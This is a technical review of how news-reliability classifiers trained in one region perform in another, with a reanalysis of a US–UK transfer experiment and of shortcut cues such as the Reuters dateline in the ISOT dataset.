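# How misinformation classifiers trained on one region's news perform on another's

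## How news classifiers are trained and what changes between regions

A misinformation classifier is a program that sorts news articles by their text into two classes, usually reliable and unreliable. Research on these classifiers grew quickly after the 2016 American presidential election. Horne, Gruppi and Adalı pointed out in *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?* (2020) that much of this research used American news or ignored where publishers were based. A classifier trained on one country's news may later have to label another's, where different outlets write about different people and a different body may decide what counts as unreliable. Horne and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between the United States and the United Kingdom and found reason for concern.

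### From an article to a label

Researchers usually train news classifiers with supervised learning. They collect articles that are already labeled and convert each text into a list of numbers, called its representation. A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A new article is converted in the same way, and the classifier computes a score, which is compared with a threshold to assign a reliability label.

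The classifier measures how closely an article resembles the training texts that carried each label, without checking whether its claims are true. If an article reports that a minister has resigned, the classifier does not look up whether she has. Comparing texts this way can work because unreliable news often differs in style from reliable news, as Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2021) explain in *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are*. The results depend on which similarities the text representation preserves.

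The oldest representation still in wide use is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It counts how often each word occurs in an article and multiplies the count by a weight that is larger for rarer words. In the textbook version, the weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of articles in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 articles, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 0, and a word that occurs in ten gets about 6.9. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then learns one coefficient per word, adds up the weighted counts and converts the sum into a probability. The coefficients show which words push an article towards which label. But a classifier trained on American news has no coefficient for "Holyrood", the seat of the Scottish Parliament, if the word never occurred in training. Word counts also discard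 order and meaning. Le and Mikolov (2014) observed in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* that "powerful" is as far from "strong" as it is from "Paris".

Style features measure how an article is written and ignore most of its vocabulary. The set that recurs in this literature is NELA (the name, from "news landscape", also belongs to a series of data sets), which has 194 features in five groups: style, complexity, bias, affect and moral. *C-QUERI* (2025), a work on congressional questioning that borrows some of these features, describes the bias group as including counts of hedge words, assertive verbs and report verbs, and the affect group as including sentiment scores and counts of strongly negative words. Horne and colleagues fed such features to random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, and to support vector machines, which find the boundary that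 leaves the widest gap between two classes. These features appeal for transfer between regions because every country's press uses hedges and long sentences, while local names such as "Holyrood" are not used everywhere.

Le and Mikolov proposed a document embedding that later work calls Doc2Vec. It represents each document as a short, dense list of numbers, which training adjusts until they help predict the document's words. Horne and colleagues used 100 numbers per article. No single number has a readable meaning, but articles with similar wording get similar lists.

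A transformer such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa is a neural network already trained on a very large amount of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer and continues the training on labelled articles. The network uses word order and context, so it can also pick up any phrase that happens to go with a label. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, gave RoBERTa the headline and body together and cut the text off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left out the end of long articles. A newer method requires no training on labelled news. Instead, the user gives a large language model a written instruction, sometimes with a few examples. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with TF-IDF and fine-tuned transformers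 on the same data.

### Labels for claims, articles and publishers

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of data set: those in which experts fact-check single claims, those in which they judge whole articles, and those in which they rate publishers on their record. Labels on smaller units are better but take more work to produce. A claim-level label may be exactly right about one sentence, but someone has to research that sentence, and claim-level data sets tend to leave out opinion and speculation that nobody can verify. An article-level label has to give one verdict on a text that may contain twenty true statements and a single blatant lie.

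Rating publishers takes less work than labelling individual articles, because one rating covers thousands of articles. Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, collected 713,534 articles from 194 outlets over ten months of 2018. Experts could not have fact-checked that many articles, and by the time they had labelled enough of them, the articles would have been out of date. The researchers instead gathered publisher ratings from eight assessment sites to use in place of article labels, a technique called distant supervision. It also provides a label for a new article from a rated publisher as soon as the article appears.

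The rating often comes from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a volunteer-run website that assesses news outlets. Its published method, as Nørregaard and colleagues described it in 2019, averages an outlet's scores for wording and headlines, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation. Researchers reduce MBFC's categories to two classes in different ways. Verhoeven and colleagues counted publishers in the "Questionable Source", "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience" and "Satire" categories as unreliable and all others as reliable. Horne and colleagues used MBFC's factuality score, counting outlets that scored four or five as reliable and those that scored one or two as unreliable, and excluded those in between.

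Copying a publisher's rating to every article creates errors that are easy to find. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a *Daily Mail* story from September 2018 on the politician Roy Moore's lawsuit against the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. MBFC rated the newspaper's factual reporting as low, so the story is labeled unreliable, although it is accurate and closely resembles what the BBC and other well-rated outlets published that day. Verhoeven and colleagues defend the practice by assuming only that an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual than one from an unreliable publisher. That seems reasonable as a claim about averages, but a classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the publisher's rating, and its score measures how well it does that.

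Classifiers can learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have no stable link to reliability. If one unreliable website ends every article with the same request for donations, the request predicts the label "unreliable" very well as long as that website supplies the articles. In another country, the request may be absent, or a respectable charity-funded newsroom may use nearly the same words. The risk is greatest when a data set has few publishers per class, because a classifier can then score well by telling a handful of house styles apart.

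### Three kinds of shift

In this section, x is the text of an article (or its representation) and y is its label. P(x) is the distribution of texts, or how common each kind of article is. P(y) is the share of reliable and unreliable articles, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given text. Domain shift is any difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) sorted out the field's inconsistent terminology and gave the definitions that most later work follows.

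Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, American news often covers Congress and Medicare, while British news often covers Westminster and the National Health Service. Raters would judge a given report on hospital waiting times the same way in Ohio and Leeds, and only the frequency of such reports differs.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(y), the share of articles in each class, while P(x|y), the distribution of features within each class, stays the same. The right answer for a particular text can still change, a point that *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes in general terms. Suppose that researchers train a classifier on a set in which half the articles are unreliable, then use it in a second country where one in ten is. If certain wording is four times as common in unreliable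 articles as in reliable ones, an article with that wording has an 80% chance of being unreliable in the training set. In the second country the chance is about 31%, so a classifier that still flags such articles will usually be wrong.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same text would get a different label. For example, if one country's rating body classifies satirical websites as unreliable and another's exempts them, the same satirical article gets opposite labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regarded concept shift as the hardest of the three. The terminology is still not settled. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a broad review, uses "label shift" for a change in P(y|x).

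Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the features determine the class, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift for problems in which the class determines the features, as a disease determines its symptoms. News does not fit either category neatly, because when articles are labelled with their publisher's rating, the publisher determines both the text and the label. Outlets of every kind reprint agency stories, so an identical text can appear under both a reliable and an unreliable publisher, and P(y|x) for that text is the proportion of its copies that sit on unreliable sites. If the mix of publishers changes, P(y|x) changes too, even if the rating rules stay the same.

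A move to another country probably changes several of these quantities at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mentioned such combinations only for completeness, and thought them rare and impossible to solve. More recently, *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies one family of combined shifts and notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift do not cover common adaptation tasks. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Someone with unlabelled British articles can see that they differ from the American ones, but not whether this is because the topics are different or because fewer of the articles are unreliable, and the two causes call for different corrections.

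### A limit on the error in the second country

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result on how badly a classifier can do after such a move. Let h be a classifier trained on American news. Its error rate on British news obeys

error of h on British news ≤ error of h on American news + ½d + λ

(A version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the number of articles grows.)

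The first term is the familiar one, the error on fresh articles from the training region. More data and better training bring it down.

The second term is half of d, a divergence between the American and British distributions of text. Two classifiers from the same family as h, such as two sets of TF-IDF coefficients, may disagree with each other more often on one region's articles than on the other's. The divergence d is twice the largest difference in disagreement rate that any such pair can produce. Its definition doesn't use reliability labels, so researchers can estimate the term from unlabelled articles.

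The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of American and British error rates that any single classifier in the family achieves. If even the classifier with the smallest sum does badly, no amount of training on American news can be expected to produce a good classifier for British news.

The bound follows from three inequalities. On British articles, h's error rate is at most the best joint classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate on British articles is at most their disagreement rate on American articles plus ½d. They can disagree on an American article only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on American articles is at most the sum of their error rates there.

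With invented numbers, an American error of 5%, a half-divergence of 10% and a λ of 8% guarantee a British error of at most 23%. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a quantity closely related to d by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives one version of this estimate as 2(1 − 2e), where e is that classifier's error rate, so the estimate is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. British spelling and place names make American and British articles easy to separate, and half of 2 is 1, so the bound may permit an error of 100%, in which case it still holds but is useless. A large divergence also does not prove that a classifier will fail, because h may not rely on anything that differs between the countries.

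λ deserves the most attention where labels come from different rating bodies. Suppose that one text in ten, in both countries, is of a kind that the American raters call reliable and the British raters call unreliable. Whatever a classifier does with those texts, it is wrong about them in one country or the other, so λ is at least 10%. Better training cannot reduce this term, because λ does not depend on h at all. A richer family of classifiers can lower it where the old family was too crude to fit both countries, but not where the labels contradict each other.

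The bound has encouraged researchers to reduce its middle term by learning representations in which the two countries' articles look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which this succeeds and the training error is small, but the classifier still fails in the new domain. It also proves that whenever the label shares differ, there is a trade-off between making the domains look alike and keeping error low in both. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms of this kind "fundamentally flawed" in that case. If the representation makes the two sets of articles indistinguishable, the classifier must flag the same share of each. A classifier that is perfect in a training region where half the articles are unreliable will therefore flag half the articles in a test region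 where only a tenth are unreliable, so at least 40% of its labels there will be wrong.

### Three ways to divide the data

The way in which researchers divide their articles between training and testing decides which of these shifts a test can reveal. Horne and colleagues define three divisions. (They write "source" for publisher, and other papers write "site".)

An article split sets aside a random fifth of the articles for testing, so the same publishers appear in both the training and test sets. This simulates labeling new articles from publishers already in the training data. It is the easiest case and arguably the least useful, because, as Zhou and colleagues note, anyone who wants to block known unreliable publishers can keep a list of them.

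A publisher split reserves all articles from a fifth of the publishers for testing. This simulates encountering an unfamiliar website, such as one created during an election campaign. The classifier can't rely on shortcuts based on a particular outlet's habits.

In a country split, the reliable publishers used for training come from one country and those used for testing come from another. This simulates a company or agency buying a classifier trained on American news and using it in Britain. Because the reliable test publishers are also new to the classifier, a drop in performance from an article split to a country split combines the effects of new publishers and a new country. Only a comparison with the publisher split can begin to separate these effects.

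### Accuracy, F1 and MCC

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 articles, 100 of them unreliable, and that a classifier produces these results:

| | Flagged as unreliable | Passed as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable articles (100) | 70 | 30 |
| Reliable articles (900) | 90 | 810 |

Accuracy is the share of articles labeled correctly, which here is (70 + 810) / 1,000, or 88%. A program that labeled every article reliable would be 90% accurate but would detect none of the unreliable ones.

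F1 is calculated for one class at a time. For the unreliable class, precision is the share of flagged articles that are actually unreliable, 70 of 160 or 0.44, and recall is the share of unreliable articles that the classifier flagged, 70 of 100 or 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.93 for the reliable class, so a paper that reports only one F1 score needs to identify the class.

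The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells. Multiply the two correct cells together, subtract the product of the two wrong cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the two row totals and the two column totals:

(70 × 810 − 90 × 30) / √(100 × 900 × 160 × 840) ≈ 0.49

A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The program that passes everything also scores 0 by convention, because the formula would divide by zero.

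Verhoeven and colleagues prefer MCC for comparisons between test sets because the meaning of an F1 score depends heavily on the share of each class. If the same classifier still catches 70% of unreliable articles and wrongly flags 10% of reliable ones, but the test set now contains 500 of each, accuracy falls from 88% to 80%, while F1 for the unreliable class rises from 0.54 to 0.78. MCC rises from 0.49 to 0.61, about half as much as F1. A difference in scores between two countries may therefore reflect only the share of unreliable articles in each test set.

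## Training on American news and testing on British news

Horne and colleagues chose American and British news partly because the two share a language, so translation can't be the reason a classifier trained on one fails on the other. They also chose the pair because the NELA-GT-2018 collection includes publishers from both countries. They found very little earlier work that compared countries; the closest was their own group's 2018 study of American and Brazilian news. Their experiment used only fifteen publishers, but it is probably still the most direct evidence of how a news classifier trained in one English-speaking country performs in another. Some of its numbers are easy to misread.

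### Fifteen publishers

Few British publishers had usable ratings. Nørregaard and colleagues found no rating from any of their eight assessment sites for 40 of the 194 outlets in the collection. At least a dozen of those 40 were British, including Channel 4 and the *Manchester Evening News*. Horne and colleagues used all five UK-based publishers that counted as reliable by their Media Bias/Fact Check scores: the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Telegraph*, *The Independent* and the *Evening Standard*. They then randomly selected five reliable American publishers (ABC News, CBS News, NPR, PBS and *USA Today*) and five unreliable publishers from any country (Infowars, Waking Times, Intellihub, True Pundit and Activist Post). They sampled 1,000 articles from each of the fifteen publishers so that no prolific outlet could dominate.

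Both classifiers in this experiment are trained to separate reliable publishers from the same five unreliable ones. The reliable publishers are the five American ones for the US-trained classifier and the five British ones for the UK-trained classifier.

The researchers trained random forests and support vector machines (SVMs) on NELA features and, separately, on Doc2Vec embeddings. An SVM needs its inputs on a common scale, or a word count in the hundreds would outweigh a ratio between 0 and 1. A random forest doesn't, since each branch of a tree compares one feature with one threshold, but the researchers ran the forests both with and without scaling. They repeated the article split and the publisher split 20 times each and averaged the results. They ran the country split once in each direction.

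| Classifier and features | Reliable training news | Article split | Publisher split (± standard deviation) | Country split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, NELA | US | 0.904 | 0.665 ± 0.21 | 0.488 |
| | UK | 0.873 | 0.689 ± 0.12 | 0.784 |
| Random forest, Doc2Vec | US | 0.870 | 0.635 ± 0.24 | 0.682 |
| | UK | 0.874 | 0.642 ± 0.22 | 0.612 |
| Random forest, NELA, scaled | US | 0.860 | 0.437 ± 0.37 | 0.755 |
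| | UK | 0.854 | 0.440 ± 0.28 | 0.820 |
| Random forest, Doc2Vec, scaled | US | 0.850 | 0.611 ± 0.27 | 0.742 |
| | UK | 0.861 | 0.610 ± 0.25 | 0.700 |
| SVM, NELA, scaled | US | 0.850 | 0.790 ± 0.14 | 0.413 |
| | UK | 0.850 | 0.762 ± 0.12 | 0.648 |
| SVM, Doc2Vec, scaled | US | 0.885 | 0.787 ± 0.11 | 0.621 |
| | UK | 0.884 | 0.857 ± 0.08 | 0.532 |

Horne and colleagues first present results for US-trained classifiers with NELA features. The random forest fell from 0.904 on the article split to 0.488 on British news, and the SVM fell from 0.850 to 0.413. They called this worse than random chance and concluded that such models do not generalize between the two countries. But no other score in the last column of their table is below 0.5, and the column's twelve scores average 0.65. The UK-trained forest with scaled NELA features lost only 3.4 points, from 0.854 to 0.820.

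In six of the table's twelve rows, the country-split score is higher than the publisher-split score. Taken at face value, this would mean that a classifier often does better on news from a foreign country than on news from a new publisher at home. That is odd, because every reliable publisher in the foreign country is also new to the classifier.

### What the country-split score measures

The likely explanation is that the country-split test set contained no unreliable articles. Horne and colleagues say they tested on all the data from the other country, but they assigned the unreliable publishers to neither country. Their results also refer to models trained on reliable US news and "tested on reliable UK news".

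The scores also suggest that the test set contained no articles from the unreliable publishers. If half of it had been unreliable articles used in training, a random forest's accuracy could hardly have dropped below 0.5, because a random forest reproduces the labels of its own training articles almost perfectly. One forest scored 0.488. If half had instead been unreliable articles held back from training, the US-trained SVM with NELA features should have scored about 0.425 even if it mislabelled every British article, since it got about 85% of held-back articles right in the article split, but it scored 0.413.

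If this reading is correct, each number in the last column is the share of reliable articles that the classifier passed as reliable. A score of 0.488 would mean that the US-trained forest flagged about 2,560 of 5,000 articles from the BBC, *The Guardian* and the other three as unreliable, which would make it useless in Britain. But 50% would not be a natural chance level, because the test set would contain only reliable articles. A coin toss would score 50%, a program that passed everything would score 100%, and one that flagged everything would score 0%.

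High scores in that column are just as hard to interpret. The UK-trained forest that labelled 82% of American articles reliable scored only 0.440 on the publisher split, where most of the errors were unreliable articles labelled reliable. It may have scored well on American news mainly because it labelled most unfamiliar text reliable. Horne and colleagues noticed that scaling the forest's features gave the best country-split results and the worst publisher-split results. They attributed this to the forests having trouble with unseen unreliable publishers but not with unseen reliable ones. That explanation works only if the country split contained no unseen unreliable publishers.

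The last column should therefore be compared with the share of *reliable* articles that each classifier passed when their publishers were new to it but came from the training country, rather than with the publisher-split accuracy. Horne and colleagues plot this share for only a few models, but they report that every model misclassified articles from unseen unreliable publishers more often than articles from unseen reliable ones. The share must therefore be higher, at least roughly, than the overall publisher-split accuracy, so the drop from that accuracy to the figure in the last column is a rough lower limit on the effect of changing country.

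The US-trained SVM with NELA features passed more than 79% of articles from unfamiliar American publishers and 41% of those from British ones, a loss of at least about 38 points. The US-trained forest with unscaled NELA features lost at least 18 points, and the UK-trained SVM with Doc2Vec at least 32. All four SVM rows show a loss. In the six rows with the odd ordering, the lower limit on the loss is below zero, so it doesn't establish whether there was one. The fairer comparison therefore still shows a loss between countries, most clearly for the SVMs, although it is smaller than the drop from 0.904 to 0.488 suggests.

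### Unseen unreliable publishers

Every classifier in the experiment did worse on new publishers than on familiar ones, and the unreliable publishers caused most of the drop. Horne and colleagues compared publishers on each NELA feature and found much more variation among the unreliable outlets than among the American or British ones. They suggest, plausibly, that large newsrooms have style guides, copy editors and trained journalists, which make their prose more alike, while a conspiracy website can be written however its owner likes. A classifier trained on a few such websites therefore learns little about how others are written.

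The exact publisher-split figures are unreliable. Each of the 20 test sets held a fifth of the ten publishers, so its articles came from only two outlets. If the researchers drew the two at random, both came from the same class in about 44% of cases. The classifier was then tested on only that class, after training on three publishers from it and five from the other. This is enough to explain standard deviations as large as 0.37, which mean that classifiers got nearly everything right on some test sets and nearly everything wrong on others. The SVMs' scores varied less, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 0.14, and fell less from the article split to the publisher split. The UK-trained SVM with Doc2Vec dropped only 2.7 points.

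Horne and colleagues expected that more data would help. They pointed to an earlier experiment with similar models in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019), which used 16 mainstream and 16 unreliable publishers, left out ten at a time, and repeated this 50 times. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unreliable article a higher "unreliable" score than a randomly chosen mainstream one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). ROC AUC fell from 0.94 on familiar publishers to 0.86 on new ones. The 0.86 is much higher than 0.665 but hard to compare with it, because ROC AUC does not depend on where the classifier sets its threshold, so a classifier can rank articles well and still mislabel half of them. The 2019 features also included whether the publisher had a Wikipedia page, which is not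 a property of the text and was among the most useful features. Even with ten publishers in each test set, ROC AUC ranged from about 0.40 to 1.0, depending on which ten they were.

A closer comparison suggests that more publishers did not help much. Gruppi and colleagues used 25 reliable and 27 unreliable publishers from the same collection, again with 1,000 articles each, and tested random forests on the fifth of publishers left out of training. With NELA features, accuracy was 0.689, compared with 0.665 and 0.689 for the forests in the US–UK experiment, which used ten publishers. About 68% of the errors involved unreliable publishers, rising to 86% when averaged word embeddings replaced the NELA features. The evidence that classifiers struggle with new unreliable publishers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they struggle with new countries. A classifier may also fail abroad partly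 because it memorised its home publishers, which makes it harder to attribute the failure to the change of country.

### Why the direction of transfer matters

With NELA features, UK-trained classifiers did better on American news than US-trained classifiers did on British news. The gap was 30 points for the unscaled forest, 24 for the SVM and 7 for the scaled forest. Horne and colleagues looked for the cause in the forests' feature importances, which measure how much each feature contributes to separating the two classes. The rankings were similar in both countries, but importance was concentrated in a few features in the US-trained forest and spread more evenly in the UK-trained one. A classifier that depends on a few features will do badly wherever those features behave differently, and they suspected that the more even spread helped the UK-trained forest.

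That may well be right for the NELA forests. But it can't be a general fact about British and American news, because with Doc2Vec the US-trained classifiers did better in all three pairs, by 4 to 9 points. Horne and colleagues do not discuss this reversal. It could be due to chance, since the differences are small and each comes from a single run.

One possible explanation is that UK-trained classifiers learn to separate British news from American news. The researchers could locate only two of the unreliable publishers, Infowars and True Pundit, and both are American. If the others also write mostly about America, a UK-trained classifier can do well without detecting reliability, but it will misclassify reliable American outlets such as NPR. A US-trained classifier would have no such shortcut, because both of its classes would be American. Doc2Vec is built from an article's words, so it should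 reflect nationality much more strongly than counts of hedges and commas do. UK-trained Doc2Vec classifiers should therefore do very well on new publishers and poorly on American news. The SVM fits this well, scoring 0.857 on new publishers and 0.532 on American news. The forests fit it less well. If nationality were an easy cue, the UK-trained forests should also have beaten the US-trained ones on new publishers, but they were level.

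The overlap between nationality and label might explain why the UK-trained SVM performs only slightly worse on new British publishers but much worse on American ones, which would otherwise look like the clearest case of a country effect in the table. The US-trained SVM with NELA features is less exposed to this problem because its training data included no British news with either label, so its loss of 38 points or more is better evidence of a country effect.

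Scaling a feature by subtracting one fixed number and dividing by another does not change how a random forest splits the articles, because the thresholds in its trees move with the feature. Yet after scaling, the US-trained NELA forest passed 75.5% of British articles, up from 48.8%, and its accuracy on new publishers fell from 0.665 to 0.437, so the processing must have done something more. One possibility is that the researchers normalised each article's whole list of features to the same overall size, which would change how articles rank on any one feature. Another is that they scaled training and test articles separately, which would remove average differences between British and American writing and so roughly correct for the change of country. They describe the features only as "scaled and normalized", and the two possibilities would have quite different implications for anyone trying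 to reproduce the 0.820.

### Other differences between the two groups

Four of the five American publishers are broadcasters, and four of the five British ones are newspapers or began as newspapers. A broadcaster's website tends to carry short reports and material adapted from its programmes, while a newspaper's also has columns, long features and reviews. Measures such as sentence length and the number of quotation marks or opinion words could easily reflect that difference. A classifier trained on ABC, CBS, NPR, PBS and *USA Today* might also have performed poorly on *The New York Times*, and the study's design could not show this. Testing it on a second random draw of American publishers would have been an easy check.

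The American and British articles may also come from different months. The British feeds of *The Guardian* and the BBC begin on 20 and 30 July 2018 in the list that Nørregaard and colleagues published, nearly six months after the collection started. If the American articles are spread over the whole ten months, some of the difference between the countries comes from changes in what was in the news. This is probably a minor factor. In the 2019 experiment by Horne and colleagues, ROC AUC for unreliable against mainstream news fell only from 0.94 to 0.87 over 38 weeks, a small loss compared with those in the table above.

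The same list has no rating for either of those feeds. Horne and colleagues presumably gave each one its parent organisation's score, which seems harmless for the BBC and *The Guardian*. The collection also has a separate feed of the BBC's American news, which Gruppi and colleagues used. Running a US-trained classifier on both BBC feeds would keep the publisher and its rating fixed while changing the country covered. This would be a cleaner test than comparing ten different organisations, and nobody seems to have tried it.

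The largest gap in the design is that it has no class for unreliable British news. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked comparable sets of unreliable American and unreliable British news. Their experiment can show how often a US-trained classifier would wrongly label a respectable British newspaper as unreliable, but not how often it would miss a British conspiracy website. A regulator or platform in Britain would presumably want the classifier for detecting such websites.

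### Training on both countries at once

Horne and colleagues tried training on American and British news together as a remedy, but judged that it was "not good enough". On new publishers, combining the training data raised the accuracy of the unscaled Doc2Vec forest from about 0.64 to 0.815, but lowered that of the SVM with NELA features from 0.790 (US only) and 0.762 (UK only) to 0.689. They found that overall accuracy did not suffer much, but false positives increased in every setting. Because they counted reliable news as the positive class, these false positives were unreliable articles classified as reliable.

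The rise in false positives may be due mostly to an imbalance in the training set rather than to differences between British and American news. Pooling raised the number of reliable publishers in the training set to ten but left the number of unreliable ones at five. With 1,000 articles from each publisher, there were two reliable articles for every unreliable one. A classifier trained on this mixture will tend to label an article "reliable" when the text is ambiguous. Sampling 500 articles from each reliable publisher would have restored the balance, but Horne and colleagues do not mention doing this. Because of the imbalance, a program that labelled every article reliable would average about 0.667 on these test sets. By comparison, four of the six pooled classifiers scored between 0.570 and 0.694 on new publishers.

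The pooled classifiers were trained on news from both countries, so they have no score for a country left out of training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training on two countries helps with a third, such as Ireland or Australia. Horne and colleagues left open whether each country needs its own model or whether a general model could be fine-tuned for each.

### Tests since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the US–UK experiment with more publishers, with unreliable publishers from both countries, or with transformers, which have since replaced random forests in much of this research. The experiment used only fifteen publishers. The benchmark that Verhoeven and colleagues later built has 488, though it addresses a broader set of shifts.

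Gruppi and colleagues followed up their own suggestion that classifiers should use signals from outside the text. They built a network that links publishers when one copies articles from another almost word for word, and represented each publisher by its position in that network. On new publishers, a classifier using only this representation reached an accuracy of 0.802, compared with 0.689 for NELA features. The network avoided the differences in writing between countries, but the classifier still depended on which countries' publishers had been labeled. It often got Reuters and *The Guardian* wrong, because the outlets that copied them were largely mainstream British ones for which the researchers had no labels. When *The Guardian* was held out of training, hardly any publisher near it in the network was known to be reliable. Adding text features corrected these errors.

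*News about Global North considered Truthful!* (Mandava, P and Bhadra, 2025) is the closest later work in English to a split by country. It compares news from India with news from what it calls the Global North. The Northern data is ISOT, a widely used collection of real and fake articles, and the Indian data combines three public collections. The researchers trained FNDNet, a neural network designed to detect fake news, on one region and tested it on the other. Unlike the US–UK experiment, theirs had both real and fake articles in each test set, and they published the full counts. The accuracy and MCC below are calculated from those counts.

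| Trained on → tested on | Fake, flagged | Fake, passed | Real, flagged | Real, passed | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North → India | 455 | 482 | 285 | 605 | 58% | 0.17 |
| India → Global North | 90 | 847 | 6 | 884 | 53% | 0.20 |

Both classifiers did badly, since calling every article fake would have been right 51% of the time. The Northern-trained classifier missed about half of the Indian fake news and flagged a third of the real news. The Indian-trained classifier labeled nearly everything real and missed 90% of the fake articles, although the articles it did flag were almost always fake. Had Mandava and colleagues tested on real news alone, as Horne and colleagues seem to have done, the Indian-trained classifier would have appeared to transfer very well, scoring 99% compared with 68% for the Northern-trained one.

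They explain the second row by saying that Indian publishers have little reason to invent stories about distant countries. In their Indian data, "United States" appears in 5.1% of real articles and 1.2% of fake ones. A classifier trained on that data can treat American and European names as a sign that an article is real, but in ISOT such names are common in both real and fake articles. This explanation fits the counts well, but they did not remove the names and run the test again. They also report no scores for either classifier on news from its own region, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure came from the change of region.

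ISOT is a poor stand-in for the Global North. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) notes that all of its real articles come from Reuters, so a classifier trained on it can simply recognize one agency's house style. The paper also reports a test of transfer between ISOT and WELFake, another English-language collection, that was not intended to compare countries. F1 was 0.006 in one direction and 0.251 in the other, compared with 0.986 within a single collection. Because scores can fall this far between two English-language data sets, the Indian result is not strong evidence about geography.

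## Classifiers that learn the publisher instead of reliability

In the American–British experiment, classifiers did worse on new publishers, which suggests that news classifiers learn to recognise the publishers they were trained on. This is of little use in a country with different publishers. Several groups have tried to measure how much of a classifier's score comes from recognising publishers.

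### How copied labels reward recognition

When every article is labeled with its publisher's rating, any cue that identifies a publisher also predicts the label of all its articles. If the data is split by article, so that the same publishers appear in the training and test sets, the cue works equally well in both and the classifier scores highly. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) warned that models trained on such labels might learn the characteristics of each publisher rather than those of fake news.

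Nothing in the training data favours learning reliability over learning the publisher. Verma (2026) makes this point in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of the ISOT collection. No publisher there appears under both labels, so training cannot separate a rule about accuracy from a rule about who published the article. When article labels are copied from publishers' ratings, the publisher rule fits them better than the accuracy rule does. For example, a classifier that recognised the *Daily Mail* would match the label on its story about Roy Moore, but one that checked the facts would not.

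The most obvious cue is the publisher's name, which may appear in a dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters)" or in a phrase such as "told *The Guardian*". A word-count classifier can use it with a single large coefficient. A reporter's name in a byline works nearly as well, because most reporters write for one outlet at a time. Another cue is boilerplate, the text a website adds to every page, such as photo credits and invitations to subscribe. House style, which includes an outlet's spelling, forms of address and ways of attributing quotations, is harder to see. It usually takes many of these habits together to identify a publisher.

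An invented example shows how a cue of this kind can fail in another region. In the training region, 80% of reliable articles and 5% of unreliable ones have a dateline that names a news agency. A classifier labels an article reliable if it has the dateline and unreliable if it doesn't. Out of 100 reliable and 100 unreliable articles, it gets 80 and 95 right, an accuracy of 87.5%. Newspapers in the test region credit agencies differently, and the dateline appears in only 10% of reliable articles and 5% of unreliable ones. The same rule gets 10 and 95 right there, an accuracy of 52.5%. It labels 90 of the 100 reliable articles as unreliable, although the journalism may be just as good. The chance that an article without the dateline is unreliable drops from 83% in the training region to 51% in the test region.

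### The Reuters dateline

The ISOT dataset is a real example, and it is more extreme than the invented one. All of its 21,417 real articles come from Reuters. Verma found the agency's name in 99.21% of them and in 0.04% of the 23,481 fake articles, which come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A program that only searched for the name would classify about 99.6% of the articles correctly.

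*FakeSwarm* (2023) notes that texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real. Removing that information barely lowers classifiers' scores, which does not support the paper's description of the remaining collection as "as objective and unbiased as possible". Verma trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF counts, and its F1 for the fake class was 0.9935 with the agency's name left in and 0.9886 with every mention removed. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reran a neural network that Nasir and colleagues had published in 2021. Its accuracy was 0.995 on the original articles and 0.987 on a "scrubbed" version.

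Removing the agency's name lowers performance so little because other cues also identify the publisher. Verma found that 19.37% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set, and removing these duplicates as well as the name brought F1 down to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the 100 words with the largest coefficients, which lowered F1 to 0.9600, and deleting the top 1,000 lowered it to 0.9263. The deleted words included some that have little to do with whether a story is true. Reuters constantly uses "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video", "featured", "image" and "getty" come from captions and photo credits on the fake-news sites.

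A classifier can score highly on ISOT without seeing the body of the article, where the dateline is. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023) trained six transformers on ISOT headlines alone, and four reached 99.9% accuracy. When the same kinds of model were trained on one collection and tested on another, their F1 scores were mostly near 50 out of 100, which the paper treats as guessing.

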